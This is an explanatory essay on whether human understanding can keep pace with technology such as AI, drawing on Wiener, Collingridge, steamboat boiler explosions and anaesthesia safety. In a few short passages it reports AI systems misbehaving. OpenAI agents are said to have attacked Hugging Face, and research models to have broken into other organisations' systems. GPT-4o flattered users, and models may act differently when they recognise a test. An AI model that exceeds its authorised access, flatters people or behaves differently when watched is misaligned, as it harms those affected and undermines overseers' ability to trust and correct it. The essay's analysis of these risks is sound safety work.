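# Can human understanding keep pace with a fast-developing technology well enough to keep it safe?

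## What understanding a technology means, and how the question arose

Debates about the safety of a new technology are often about how well people understand it. Engineers, doctors and regulators have at times accepted machines and medicines that none of them could fully explain, and they have also had serious accidents with machines whose physics they knew well. The question has returned with artificial intelligence (AI) because the companies building the most capable systems acknowledge that they cannot explain in detail how those systems produce their output.

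One issue is whether people must know how a technology works to use it safely. Another is whether knowledge, and the rules that depend on it, can develop as fast as the technology does. Writers on technology policy call the tendency to fall behind the "pacing problem." Both issues are older than modern AI, and both depend on what "understanding" means.

### Four kinds of understanding

The word covers several kinds of knowledge, and different people usually hold them. A car is a convenient example.

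- Mechanistic understanding means knowing the internal causes that produce a system's behaviour. A mechanic has it when she can trace a loss of power to a worn fuel pump and explain the connection.
- Behavioural understanding means being able to predict what a system does from observing it, without knowing the causes inside. A tester who has braked the same car hundreds of times on a wet road can tell a buyer how far it will travel before it stops, even if he has never opened the brakes.
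- Operator's understanding is what the person using a technology must know to use it safely. For a driver this includes the pedals, the distance to leave in rain and the warning lights that mean "stop now".
- System-level understanding means knowing how a technology behaves together with the people, machines and organisations around it. A traffic engineer needs it to work out what a closed lane will do to a city at rush hour.

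People often have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. Most drivers could not explain how a fuel pump works, yet many drive safely for decades. A mechanic who can rebuild an engine may not know why a queue forms three miles behind a closed lane. "We do not understand it" can therefore be true of a car in one sense and false in another, and the statement is of little use unless the speaker says which knowledge is missing and who lacks it.

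Statements about AI need the same care. In September 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote of increasingly capable AI that "no one fully understands the consequences of this", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. His remark is about system-level understanding, and it would remain true even if engineers could explain every computation inside OpenAI's models.

Behavioural understanding can become very good without any mechanistic understanding. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* says that astronomers relied for a thousand years on epicycles, circles upon circles that gave usable predictions of the planets' positions. It contrasts these with Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for the nerve impulse, which predicted the shape of the electrical signal and also explained it, by sodium entering the cell quickly and potassium leaving slowly.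 AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is like the epicycles in that it is extraordinarily accurate but offers no explanatory model that a person could learn. Such knowledge depends on the next case resembling the earlier ones, so the tester's wet-road figures can't be relied on for ice.

A person may also understand the subject of an AI system's output without understanding the system. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) draws this distinction and treats understanding as something that can be spread across people and tools. But a repository that holds the right answer adds to a group's understanding only if people can connect the answer with what they are able to do.

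*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) addresses the concern that AI may give people control over nature without understanding. It argues that people who understand are still needed for now, because someone has to confirm that AI systems are reliable, and a check that relies wholly on those same systems can't do this. The reasoning is persuasive, but it doesn't settle which kind of understanding the checker needs. For some purposes it is enough to know how to test a system's behavior, while others require knowing how the system works inside.

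### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded the study of control and communication in animals and machines with his book *Cybernetics*. In December 1959 he gave a lecture in Chicago, and *Science* published an adapted version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it he argued against the common opinion that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers have not put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course.

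His counter-example was a program that learns to play checkers. A simple program gives each possible move a score, for instance

score = w₁ × (pieces gained) + w₂ × (mobility) + …

and the programmer fixes the weights w₁, w₂ and so on. A learning program stops from time to time, goes back over the record of past games and works out which weights fit the won games best. Wiener reported that such programs could outplay the people who had written them after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. Their tactics were often unforeseen, and so was the detailed weighting of their strategy.

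Wiener then conceded that people might eventually understand any machine they can make, but he saw no guarantee that they would understand it in time. Working out what a machine is doing may take longer than the machine needs to do it, or even longer than a given number of years or generations. A machine no cleverer than its operators can finish a task before they understand how it did so, simply because it is faster, and their criticism then comes too late to matter. To ward off disaster, understanding has to develop *pari passu*, at an equal pace, with the machine's performance.

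Wiener argued that an off switch is no use to operators who do not know when to press it. He compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense their position. A factory owner who sets his plant to make as many bottles as possible can stop it at any time, but he may still go bankrupt because he learns only from the unsold stock that he should have stopped six months earlier.

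Wiener concluded that if people start a process so fast and irrevocable that they cannot usefully interfere, they need to be sure beforehand that the purpose they have given the machine is the one they want. An owner who counts his bottles every week can still interfere. The argument applies to processes that move faster than the people monitoring them can respond, which is a smaller class than machines that people understand poorly.

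Arthur Samuel, an IBM computer scientist who had written a checkers program that learned, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). It has no will, he argued, and apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intention it seems to have was either specified in advance by the programmer or derived from such an intention by rules the programmer also specified. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

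Samuel and Wiener can both be right, because Samuel was writing about where a machine's behaviour comes from and Wiener about when people find out what it is. A programmer can write every rule by which a program adjusts its weights and still not know its current weights or its next move. This is consistent with Samuel's own phrase about derived intentions, since people who lay down premises do not automatically see all that follows from them. Samuel had a better case against Wiener's imagery of genies and of clever slaves who dominate their masters, but Wiener's argument about time does not require machines to have wills that conflict with people's.

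Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and described two approaches to it, only one of which aimed at a complete understanding of the intellectual processes involved. Commenting on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged the fears largely unjustified. In the same comments he put the computer's speed at a million times the brain's. Two decades of experience supported him by then, but they were a weak test of a worry about machines that learn, because people had written most of the software of that period line by line.

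### Collingridge's dilemma

Wiener noticed that the same difficulty arises between any two controllers that work at different speeds, whichever is faster. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at Aston University, described a version of it that applies to whole societies.

According to Collingridge, people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that it has, or will have, harmful effects and are able to change it. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that people tend to lack the knowledge early on and the ability to make changes later. In 1908 manufacturers and governments could easily have altered the design and use of the car, but no one could foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see these effects, changing the car had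 become slow and expensive, because other technologies had come to depend on it and would have to change too.

Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting. He advised people to make decisions whose mistakes would be quick and cheap to discover, do little damage, and be inexpensive to correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, object that later writers cite the dilemma but neglect much of his proposed response, such as keeping several technical options open and making a technology less sensitive to error. For example, a system of many small units is easier to change than one that depends on a few very large ones.

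Croy argued that the remedy works only if some prediction is possible, because correction costs money and people who cannot predict a harm cannot tell how much to spend on correction. No one in 1908, for example, could have put a price on monitoring the air for exhaust fumes. But Croy thought that some prediction is usually possible. The electric car of 1990 was new, yet its consequences were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

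Experience since 1980 supports him. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues that the record refutes the most extreme form of the dilemma, because a new technology does not always bring a new kind of risk. A factory process may be unfamiliar while the chemistry of its fumes is well understood. Regulators let millions of polluting cars onto the road and cleaned them up afterwards, but they did catch up. The article counts this as success only where the environment can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible change.

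Technologies have been harder to control when they cause harm in a new way, when the danger depends heavily on how people and institutions respond, and when the technology is a broad, loosely defined capability. General-purpose AI looks closer to this group than to factory fumes. The same model can help someone write a school essay or search for flaws in a bank's software, and much of the risk depends on who uses it and for what.

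### How developers train an AI model

Wiener's checkers program adjusted the weights of a few factors that people had chosen. An AI model in the present sense is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations that contains a very large number of adjustable weights, often billions. Developers start with random values. To train a language model, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network computes a probability for each possible next word. The program then measures the error, commonly as

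L = −ln p

where p is the probability that the network gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose the text runs "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.10. The error is then 2.30. At a probability of 0.90 it would be about 0.11.

Calculus shows how a small change in each weight w would affect the error. The program moves every weight a short way in the direction that reduces it:

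new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small step size. The program repeats this update over enormous amounts of text. Developers usually add further training, in which the program adjusts the weights to favour answers that people rated highly or that solved a set task.

No one writes down how the model should find a capital city or decline a request. Its makers know the layout of the network, the training text, the measure of error and the rule for adjusting the weights, and they can print out every finished weight. But they can't explain how the weights work together to produce a given answer. In the checkers program, each weight belonged to a named factor, such as mobility, so a reader could see what it was for. In a neural network, training produces the factors as well as the weights, and the factors have no names. Interpretability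 research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, has recovered some of these factors.

### Is this ignorance new?

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, called the lack of understanding of AI models "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which builds frontier models (the most capable at a given time) and hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability. He argued that ordinary software does something because someone programmed it to, while an AI model is more like a plant, whose gardener chooses the species and supplies water and a trellis but does not determine the exact shape. In a footnote, he acknowledged that people understand many other systems in principle but not in detail, including economies, snowflakes and human brain development.

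The footnote narrows the claim a good deal. People often have only a partial understanding of complicated things, so what's new would have to be having so partial an understanding of something they make. The plant comparison weakens even this narrower claim, because farmers and brewers relied on living things for thousands of years without knowing the mechanisms inside them.

Grace, Young and Hart (2024) set out the argument and the main objections to it in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, written for the research group AI Impacts. According to the argument, people have so far developed technology largely by understanding the relevant mechanisms, but developers now make AI systems by repeatedly modifying random ones towards desired behaviour, so they do not understand the mechanisms that result. On this view, such systems are more likely to have undesired consequences,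 which may be catastrophic if the systems are powerful.

One objection is to the historical premise, because drug development appears to have involved much trial and error with little understanding of how the drugs worked. Another is that a technology can be riskier than usual without threatening humanity as a whole, and the argument gives no estimate of scale. The objection about drugs seems historically right, and it is enough to show that "unprecedented" is wrong in its plain sense. But it does not show that the same ignorance is equally tolerable in AI, which depends on what protected patients while the mechanisms were unknown and whether AI has anything equivalent.

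Amodei's argument about speed is stronger. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way of diagnosing problems in advanced models within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). He also thought that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those estimates, understanding would come three to nine years after such systems. Both forecasts come from an interested party, and his company had aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

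Events of 2026 give the worry some support. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September, the company's president called it a "generational leap in capability", though he would be expected to praise it. Axios also quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's safety work. He wrote that auditing models was "starting to get really hard" and that keeping up would take new techniques. Hubinger's remark deserves more weight because he was admitting a difficulty in his own field.

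A more concrete sign came from the investigation of an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attackers were OpenAI's agents, AI models that use tools such as a command line to take actions over many steps. They left so much evidence that the outside investigators had to hand much of the analysis to other AI agents, which the investigators described as often unreliable. The investigators could not keep up with the record after the attack, whereas Wiener had worried about people who cannot keep up with a machine while it runs.

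### Arguing from older technologies

Steam boilers, medicines and reactors can inform a judgement about AI only by analogy. If an older technology had certain features and a certain outcome followed, and AI shares some of those features, we infer that a similar outcome is likely for AI. This inference is good only if the shared features caused the outcome and AI has no other feature that would prevent it.

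Croy's electric car passes this test, since it used the same roads as the petrol car and met many of the same drivers' needs. Drivers don't need to understand engines because a car responds to the brake the same way each day, the test track resembles the road, and some mechanic understands the engine. Whether AI has these features is disputed, so the common argument that its users likewise don't need to understand models does less well on the test.

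The choice of comparison also tends to decide the policy. Someone who thinks of AI as a medicine will ask for trials before sale, while someone who thinks of it as ordinary software will be content with updates afterwards. Each has picked out something real. It is safer to use several comparisons and to put the same questions to all of them:

1. Who understood what? The answer has to name the kind of understanding and the people who had it, because knowledge in one place may be of no help in another. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, makes this point about incidents in which research models from three AI companies broke into other organisations' systems. The companies disclosed the incidents, but outsiders had no means of reproducing or verifying what had happened.

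2. Did behaviour in tests match behaviour in use? Behavioural understanding is worth little if it did not. Amodei doubts that tests can settle whether a model deceives people, and compares them to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one.

3. How bad was the worst failure, and could people reverse it? Learning from mistakes is a reasonable policy for a technology whose mistakes are small and cheap to undo. It is a poor one where a single failure is final.

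4. Did warning come before wide use? Collingridge's car gave its warning after society had arranged itself around it. A technology that shows its faults while there are few copies leaves time to act.

5. Could the thing adapt to its overseers? A boiler does not behave differently because an inspector has arrived. Wiener's learning program, on the other hand, stopped falling for tricks that had beaten it in earlier games. An AI model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and its behaviour in the test may then be a poor guide to its behaviour anywhere else.

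## Steam boilers: use before science

High-pressure steam spread through industry and river transport in the first half of the nineteenth century, decades before anyone could reliably explain why boilers exploded. Engineers and legislators had to deal with a useful machine that regularly killed people, while disagreeing about the causes. This is another reason to doubt that such ignorance is "unprecedented".

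### What engineers knew and did not know

James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton built engines that ran on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi). Higher pressure would have made the engines more powerful and economical, but Watt opposed it because he thought the risk of explosion was unacceptable. Their patent expired in 1800, and Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States soon designed high-pressure engines. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who studies accidents, told this history in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, a 1992 article reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021).

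Accidents began almost at once. A boiler exploded at Greenwich in September 1803 after the boy trained to work the engine went off to catch eels and a labourer stopped it without releasing the safety valve. The labourer knew how to stop the engine but didn't know that the boiler would keep making steam while the fire burned. The account comes from Richard Hills's *Power from Steam*, quoted in *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005).

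According to Leveson, engineers quickly learned a lot about the engine itself, including how steam acts in the cylinder and how strong the moving parts had to be. But they had little scientific understanding of how pressure builds up inside the boiler, how corrosion weakens it or what makes it burst.

People on the American rivers knew from experience that boilers tended to explode when the water inside them was low. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the layout that made low water dangerous. Hot gases from the fire passed through flues, metal tubes that ran through the water in the boiler. On a steamboat, only about an inch of water covered the flues, compared with some 14 inches in a locomotive. The engine drove the pump that fed water to the boiler, so the pump stopped at every landing while the fire kept burning. If the water fell below the flues, the bare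 iron could become red hot and give way.

Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) point out in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* that most explosions happened at or near docks, and that boatmen of the time knew of the link with low water but not the explanation. The boatmen had behavioural understanding without mechanistic understanding, which was enough for an engineer to know what to watch.

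Corrosion was harder to watch for. In a thin cylindrical boiler the stress in the metal is roughly

stress = steam pressure × radius ÷ wall thickness

A common boiler on the western rivers was 42 inches across, with walls a quarter of an inch thick. At a steam pressure of 150 psi, the stress in the wall is 150 × 21 ÷ 0.25 = 12,600 psi. If rust eats away half the wall's thickness, the stress doubles at the same steam pressure.

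Several wrong theories circulated in the meantime. One was that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded. Another was that cold water instantly turned into an enormous quantity of steam when it touched red-hot iron. Some people blamed electricity.

The first explosion on an American steamboat killed crew members of the *Washington* in June 1816. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097 from 1816 to 1848. Other death tolls for about the same period range from 2,221, in a 1993 recount by David Denault, to 3,270, estimated by the historian Louis Hunter. By Denault's count, 79% of the deaths occurred on the western rivers, mainly the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries.

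### The Franklin Institute's experiments

In February 1830 a boiler on the *Helen McGregor* blew up at Memphis and killed perhaps sixty people. The Treasury then agreed to pay for experiments by the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts. Alexander Dallas Bache, the scientist who supervised them, put the cost at about $1,500. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls this funding the first money the federal government had advanced for private research.

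The investigators built a small glass boiler and a larger iron one. They used the glass boiler to compare the true water level with the level on the gauge. They also burst boilers in an abandoned quarry. A second group measured the strength of iron and copper at high temperatures.

The results, which the Institute submitted in 1836 and 1837, disproved several popular beliefs. Water did not break down into explosive gas. Injecting water into a boiler full of very hot steam lowered the pressure, and adding more water lowered it further. A boiler in the quarry exploded violently after the pressure had risen gradually, although Western boatmen believed that only a sudden rise could cause an explosion. An engineer who shared that belief would have been wrongly reassured by a slow rise.

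The new knowledge spread slowly. Langlois and colleagues report that the Institute published its study in its journal and printed only 500 separate copies, and that few people working on the rivers knew of it. The study circulated more widely in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in a report with a printing of 10,000. Wider circulation did not ensure that engineers would read about explosions. In December 1850, at New Orleans, the engineer of the *Knoxville* declined a pamphlet on the subject, saying that he understood his business, and the boat blew up the same day.

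### The acts of 1838 and 1852

Congress first legislated on boiler safety after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing about 150 people, or more by some counts. The act required inspections twice a year but gave no criteria for them. Boat owners paid the inspector five dollars a visit, his only income from the work, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The act also treated an explosion by itself as evidence of negligence, but few people sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

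The act of 1852 was much stricter. It set up a federal inspection service whose officers could license engineers and pilots and order changes at any time. It also required adequate feed water, iron stamped according to quality, and safety valves, one of them in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it.

Each year inspectors had to fill the boiler with water and pump it up to one and a half times its working pressure, so a boiler meant to work at 100 psi had to hold 150. The test required no theory of explosions, because the inspector only had to see whether the boiler held. Langlois and colleagues give the legal limit on working pressure as 110 psi, while Bernhardt gives 150 and adds that in practice inspectors were satisfied if they could keep boats to 170.

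A panel in Philadelphia had recommended two of these measures, a locked safety valve and pressure tests, around 1817, but the state legislature ignored it. In the following decades, many people argued that too little was known about explosions to justify regulation. The causes were indeed poorly understood, but pressure tests did not depend on understanding them, so this does not explain the 35-year delay in adopting the tests. Reluctance to interfere with private business explains more of the delay.

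The table compares the years around each act. Its figures are calculated from Langlois and colleagues' yearly rates and traffic estimates for the western rivers. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member carried one mile.

| Years | Explosions per year | Deaths per year | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 3 | 18 | 38 | 196 |
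| 1833–37 | 9 | 87 | 23 | 220 |
| 1839–43 | 8 | 63 | 10 | 81 |
| 1847–51 | 14 | 163 | 9 | 105 |
| 1853–60 | 6 | 72 | 2 | 28 |

The years 1847 to 1851 averaged more explosions and deaths per year than any earlier period in the table. But traffic grew about 32-fold between 1825 and 1850, and a given journey became much less likely to end in an explosion. A technology can become safer per use while killing more people in total, so both measures matter.

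### Research, rules or better equipment?

The explosion rate more than halved after the act of 1838, yet the act probably deserves little credit. The rate had been falling already, and when Langlois and colleagues allowed for that trend they found no significant effect. For the later act they fitted an equation of the form

ln(explosions per million person-miles) = a + b × year + c × R + other terms

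where R is 0 up to 1852 and 1 afterwards, and the other terms allow for the age of the boats and how crowded they were. They estimated c at −1.049. Since e^−1.049 is about 0.35, the explosion rate after the act was about 65% lower than the equation would otherwise predict. The corresponding fall in the death rate was 83%.

They also projected the earlier pattern forward and estimated that the traffic of 1853 to 1860 would have brought roughly 130 explosions, compared with the 47 that occurred. The projected number was more than four times the actual number in 1853 but less than twice it in 1860, because the projected rate was itself falling.

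These estimates rest on 36 yearly observations, only eight of them after the act. Safer equipment was also spreading at the time. Builders were replacing cast iron with wrought iron in the ends of boilers, and glass water gauges had become practicable around 1850. The "doctor pump" addressed the danger at landings because it could feed the boiler while the boat was stopped. Some of this equipment spread faster because the act required it, so nobody can neatly separate the act's effect from the equipment's. Still, the abrupt fall after 1852 is hard to explain by gradual improvement alone.

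Langlois and colleagues suggest that publicly funded research may have mattered more than regulation. Their evidence gives this little support, since their equation includes no measure of research and they report that few boatmen had seen the results before 1849. The experiments probably helped legislators and boiler designers, but how much they helped is unknown.

Bache and the inventor Cadwallader Evans developed the device most closely based on the research, a "safety guard" containing an alloy that melted to warn the engineer when the boiler became too hot. By 1855 the Treasury had installed it on hundreds of boats. Bernhardt reports that it apparently did not work well and that engineers considered it a nuisance that took control of the machinery away from them. They wanted to be able to raise extra power quickly, because a boat without it could hit the rocks in a swift current. Their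 resistance had ended the guard's use by the early 1860s.

The 1852 rules did not end the disasters. The *Sultana*, overloaded with released prisoners of war, exploded in 1865 and killed more than a thousand people. Experts were also still arguing about what caused explosions. In 1869 Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* declined to enter "the much-discussed topic of the ultimate causes" and blamed most explosions on careless management. A trade magazine was still rebutting the electrical theory in 1872, according to the heating-history collection *Boiler Explosions*. The 1852 rules had reduced deaths before experts agreed on the causes.

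The act did not cover boilers in factories and locomotives. Design World describes how the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded the year after the *Sultana* disaster, used its inspectors to raise standards. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued a code for testing boilers in 1884. After an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, public pressure grew for rules on how to build boilers, and the society published its general boiler code in 1915.

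In the year of the Brockton explosion, boilers killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain, which had enforced high standards since the later nineteenth century. In the 1860s, boiler explosions had killed about 70 people a year in Britain. The contrast suggests that inspection and common standards prevent deaths, although a count of the boilers in each country would make the comparison more informative. These figures predate the code of 1915, so they can't show what it achieved.

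### Leveson's warning about software

Leveson wrote her article because she thought software engineers were repeating this history. Computer hardware had improved very quickly while methods for building reliable software lagged, much as boilers had lagged behind engines. Yet engineers were putting software in charge of dangerous equipment and removing older safeguards. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, left out the usual hardware interlocks and relied on checks in the software. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave several patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, before the company added hardware protection.

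Her strongest parallel is with safety devices based on a wrong idea of how things fail. Hardware engineers often run three copies of a component and take the majority result. If each copy fails independently with probability p, the chance that at least two fail is 3p² − 2p³, or about 0.03% when p is 1%. Makers of aircraft systems applied this to software by having separate teams write versions of the same program. But hardware copies fail at random, such as through wear, whereas software fails because of mistakes in its design. If all three teams make the same mistake, the majority result is wrong and the chance of failure is still 1%. Several experiments had cast doubt on the assumption that the versions fail independently.

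Leveson wanted people to keep using computers, but to follow the example of Elihu Thomson, an electrical inventor who thought high-voltage current too dangerous as it stood and developed safety devices for it. She also praised a Canadian nuclear plant's shutdown system, which had about 6,000 lines of deliberately simple code. A British counterpart then under review had 100,000 lines and combined reactor control with emergency shutdown, two functions that engineers normally keep separate.

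The history supports Leveson's advice on simplicity better than her account of the science. She later wrote in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that effective procedures became possible only when engineers understood steam generation, well after the middle of the nineteenth century. But good practice and a crude test had already brought much of the improvement in safety. The explosion rate on the western rivers fell by about three quarters between the late 1820s and 1850, and the act of 1852 came before the science was settled.

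### Rahimi, LeCun and the cost of the interval

A similar argument arose in December 2017 in machine learning, the field that produces today's AI models. Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, called machine learning "alchemy" in a speech accepting an award at the field's leading conference. He granted that alchemy had produced useful things, such as dyes and glass, but objected that machine learning researchers relied on techniques they could not explain. He thought this was acceptable in a photo-sharing service, but not in systems that affect health care or public debate.

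Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied online that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He argued that useful devices have usually come before the theory that explains them, and among his examples was the steam engine, which preceded thermodynamics. He also thought demands for theory could do harm, because researchers had once neglected neural networks for more than ten years despite good evidence that they worked.

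LeCun was right about the order of events. Steamboats ran for decades before anyone had a sound account of boiler explosions, and much of the improvement in safety also came before then. But roughly 2,200 to 3,300 people, on the totals given earlier, died in American steamboat explosions before 1849. LeCun was defending a way of doing research and did not claim that the interval was harmless. Rahimi was worried about that interval, in uses where mistakes hurt people, and LeCun's point about the order does not address his concern. This history suggests that society can use a machine before it has the theory, provided that someone tests each one, limits how hard people may run it and has the authority to take it out of service. For most of the period to 1852, nobody on the American rivers did this effectively.

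### Failures that people could see and count

Boiler explosions were impossible to miss, and each one usually destroyed a single boat while the rest of the fleet kept running, so people had a chance to learn from them. Newspapers reported the explosions, officials could count them, and builders could make the next boiler differently. Even so, people learned slowly. After hundreds of explosions, they knew how often boilers failed and roughly when, but they could not determine why from the wreckage. The Franklin Institute had to burst boilers under controlled conditions to rule out some of the possible causes.

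Software failures are less local than boiler failures because every copy of a program has the same faults, whereas even boilers from the same workshop differ in their iron and rivets. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew the update in under 80 minutes, faster than any boilermaker could have recalled its boilers, but the computers had already crashed and many needed repair by hand.

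Millions of small harms can be harder to learn from than one wrecked steamboat. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and encouraged poor ideas. The company's tests before release had looked good, and it began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. Many people noticed the flattery, but a person who takes bad advice from an AI model may never connect the result with the model, and the case may never be counted.

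Leveson argued in 2004 that as single accidents become more damaging, engineers need to work harder to prevent the first one. Software companies can also make failures local again by releasing a new version to a small share of users before the rest. A staged release would probably have stopped the CrowdStrike fault after a few thousand crashes. Staging helps much less with a flaw that takes months to do harm, because by then the company will usually have released the version to everyone.

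## Anaesthetics and medicines: safety shown by trials

Steamboat inspectors could use a pressure test to check whether a boiler would hold, although they could not explain why other boilers had burst. Medicine has made this kind of testing systematic. Doctors prescribe many drugs even though nobody can fully explain how they work, and regulators allow this because the drugs did well in trials. Medicine is the obvious precedent for anyone who thinks AI can be safe before people understand it.

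### Anaesthesia without an agreed mechanism

William Morton, a Boston dentist, demonstrated surgery under ether in 1846. More than 300 million patients a year now have a general anaesthetic, according to *Windows to Consciousness*, and researchers still debate how the drugs work.

Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton found that the more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in fat, the more potent it is. They inferred that anaesthetics disturb the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb found the same relation in a firefly protein with no fat present, which suggested that anaesthetics bind to proteins instead. *Touch, light, wounding*, which recounts both findings, calls the mechanism unclear. Recent research focuses on the circuits that connect regions of the brain, but researchers do not yet fully understand how the main injected anaesthetics cause unconsciousness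 (Yin, Teng and colleagues, *Neural Circuit Mechanisms of General Anaesthesia Induction*, 2025).

This ignorance is only partial. Researchers have identified many of the proteins that particular anaesthetics act on, but *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* says it is still unclear which of them matter most. There may be no single answer. Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, reviews evidence that different drugs make people unresponsive through different changes in the brain. Volunteers who had stopped responding under ketamine later reported vivid experiences, unlike those given propofol or xenon. An unresponsive patient is therefore not always unconscious, so responsiveness alone is an imperfect measure of consciousness.

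### What made anaesthesia safer

Anaesthesia became much safer while this debate went on. Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues (2012), in *Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries*, combined 87 studies covering more than 21 million anaesthetics. Deaths due to anaesthesia alone fell from 357 per million before the 1970s to 52 per million in the 1970s and 1980s, and to 34 per million in the following two decades, even though patients were in worse health at the end of the period than at the start. *Improving patient safety in medicine* gives a longer series, from 1 death in 900 patients in the late nineteenth century to about 1 in 249,000 in 2005. The 2005 figure is about an eighth of the most recent rate in Bainbridge and colleagues, probably because the studies differ in their patients and in which deaths they attribute to anaesthesia.

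Anaesthetists often credit better monitoring for making anaesthesia safer. An anaesthetised patient may be unable to breathe unaided, and a misplaced breathing tube or a loose hose can cause brain damage within minutes. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in the blood by shining light through a finger. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath, so a reading near zero suggests the tube has gone into the gullet. Anaesthetists can use both devices without knowing why the drug causes unconsciousness.

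In 1986 Harvard Medical School's anaesthesia department published mandatory monitoring rules for its nine teaching hospitals. Its paper, *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986), says that the department expected resistance but met none. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar standards that October. Eichhorn (2020), in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*, describes what they required:

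- a qualified person in the room throughout the operation, because some practitioners had been leaving patients alone on a ventilator
- an oxygen analyser on the gas supply and an alarm for a disconnected ventilator
- a continuous trace of the heart's electrical activity, with blood pressure and heart rate measured at least every five minutes.

The standards only encouraged pulse oximetry at first, and made it compulsory in 1989.

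Eichhorn, who helped to write both sets of rules, reports that catastrophic accidents at Harvard fell more than fivefold afterwards, and that malpractice premiums for the anaesthesia faculty fell by 66% between 1986 and 1991. The premiums are useful evidence because insurers had no reason to favour anaesthetists. But Islam and Auerbach point out in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* that the Harvard figures included only 11 major accidents in over a million cases, with just one after the new rules, and that the difference was not statistically significant.

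Islam and Auerbach also describe a randomised trial of pulse oximetry in 20,802 patients, which found no difference in deaths or complications after surgery. The trial was too small to settle the matter, because at 34 deaths per million, anaesthesia alone would kill fewer than one patient in a group that size. There is better evidence that oximetry affects an intermediate step. It reduces episodes of low blood oxygen by 33% to 67%, according to *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries*.

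Most of the fall in deaths came before the 1986 standards, which suggests that the standards explain only part of it. Bainbridge and colleagues list training, certification, better drugs and better care after surgery among the possible causes, but say that the studies lacked the detail to test them. They also found that in the 1990s and 2000s anaesthesia alone killed 25 patients per million in more developed countries and 141 per million in less developed ones, where the rate had not fallen. Nobody in either group of countries fully understood how anaesthetics work, so the gap must have other causes. Differences in equipment and training are likely causes, although hospitals in poorer countries may also operate on more patients with severe injuries or advanced disease.

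### Aspirin and thalidomide

Bayer registered the name Aspirin in 1899. In 1971 John Vane showed that the drug works by inhibiting the formation of prostaglandins, hormone-like substances that the body uses when under attack, according to NobelPrize.org's *John R. Vane*. For the 72 years between, doctors and patients relied on behavioural understanding, which meant knowing what aspirin did to a headache or a fever. Vane's discovery was still valuable because it helped explain why aspirin irritates the stomach, whose lining prostaglandins protect, and gave chemists a target for new drugs.

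Families had been using aspirin for some 80 years when, in the early 1980s, researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from viral infections. *Reye's Syndrome in the United States from 1981 through 1997* (Belay and colleagues, 1999) reports that cases fell from 555 in 1980 to no more than 36 a year after 1986, as parents heeded warnings not to give children aspirin. Millions of people can take a medicine for decades without anyone noticing a rare harm, unless someone compares those who took it with those who did not.

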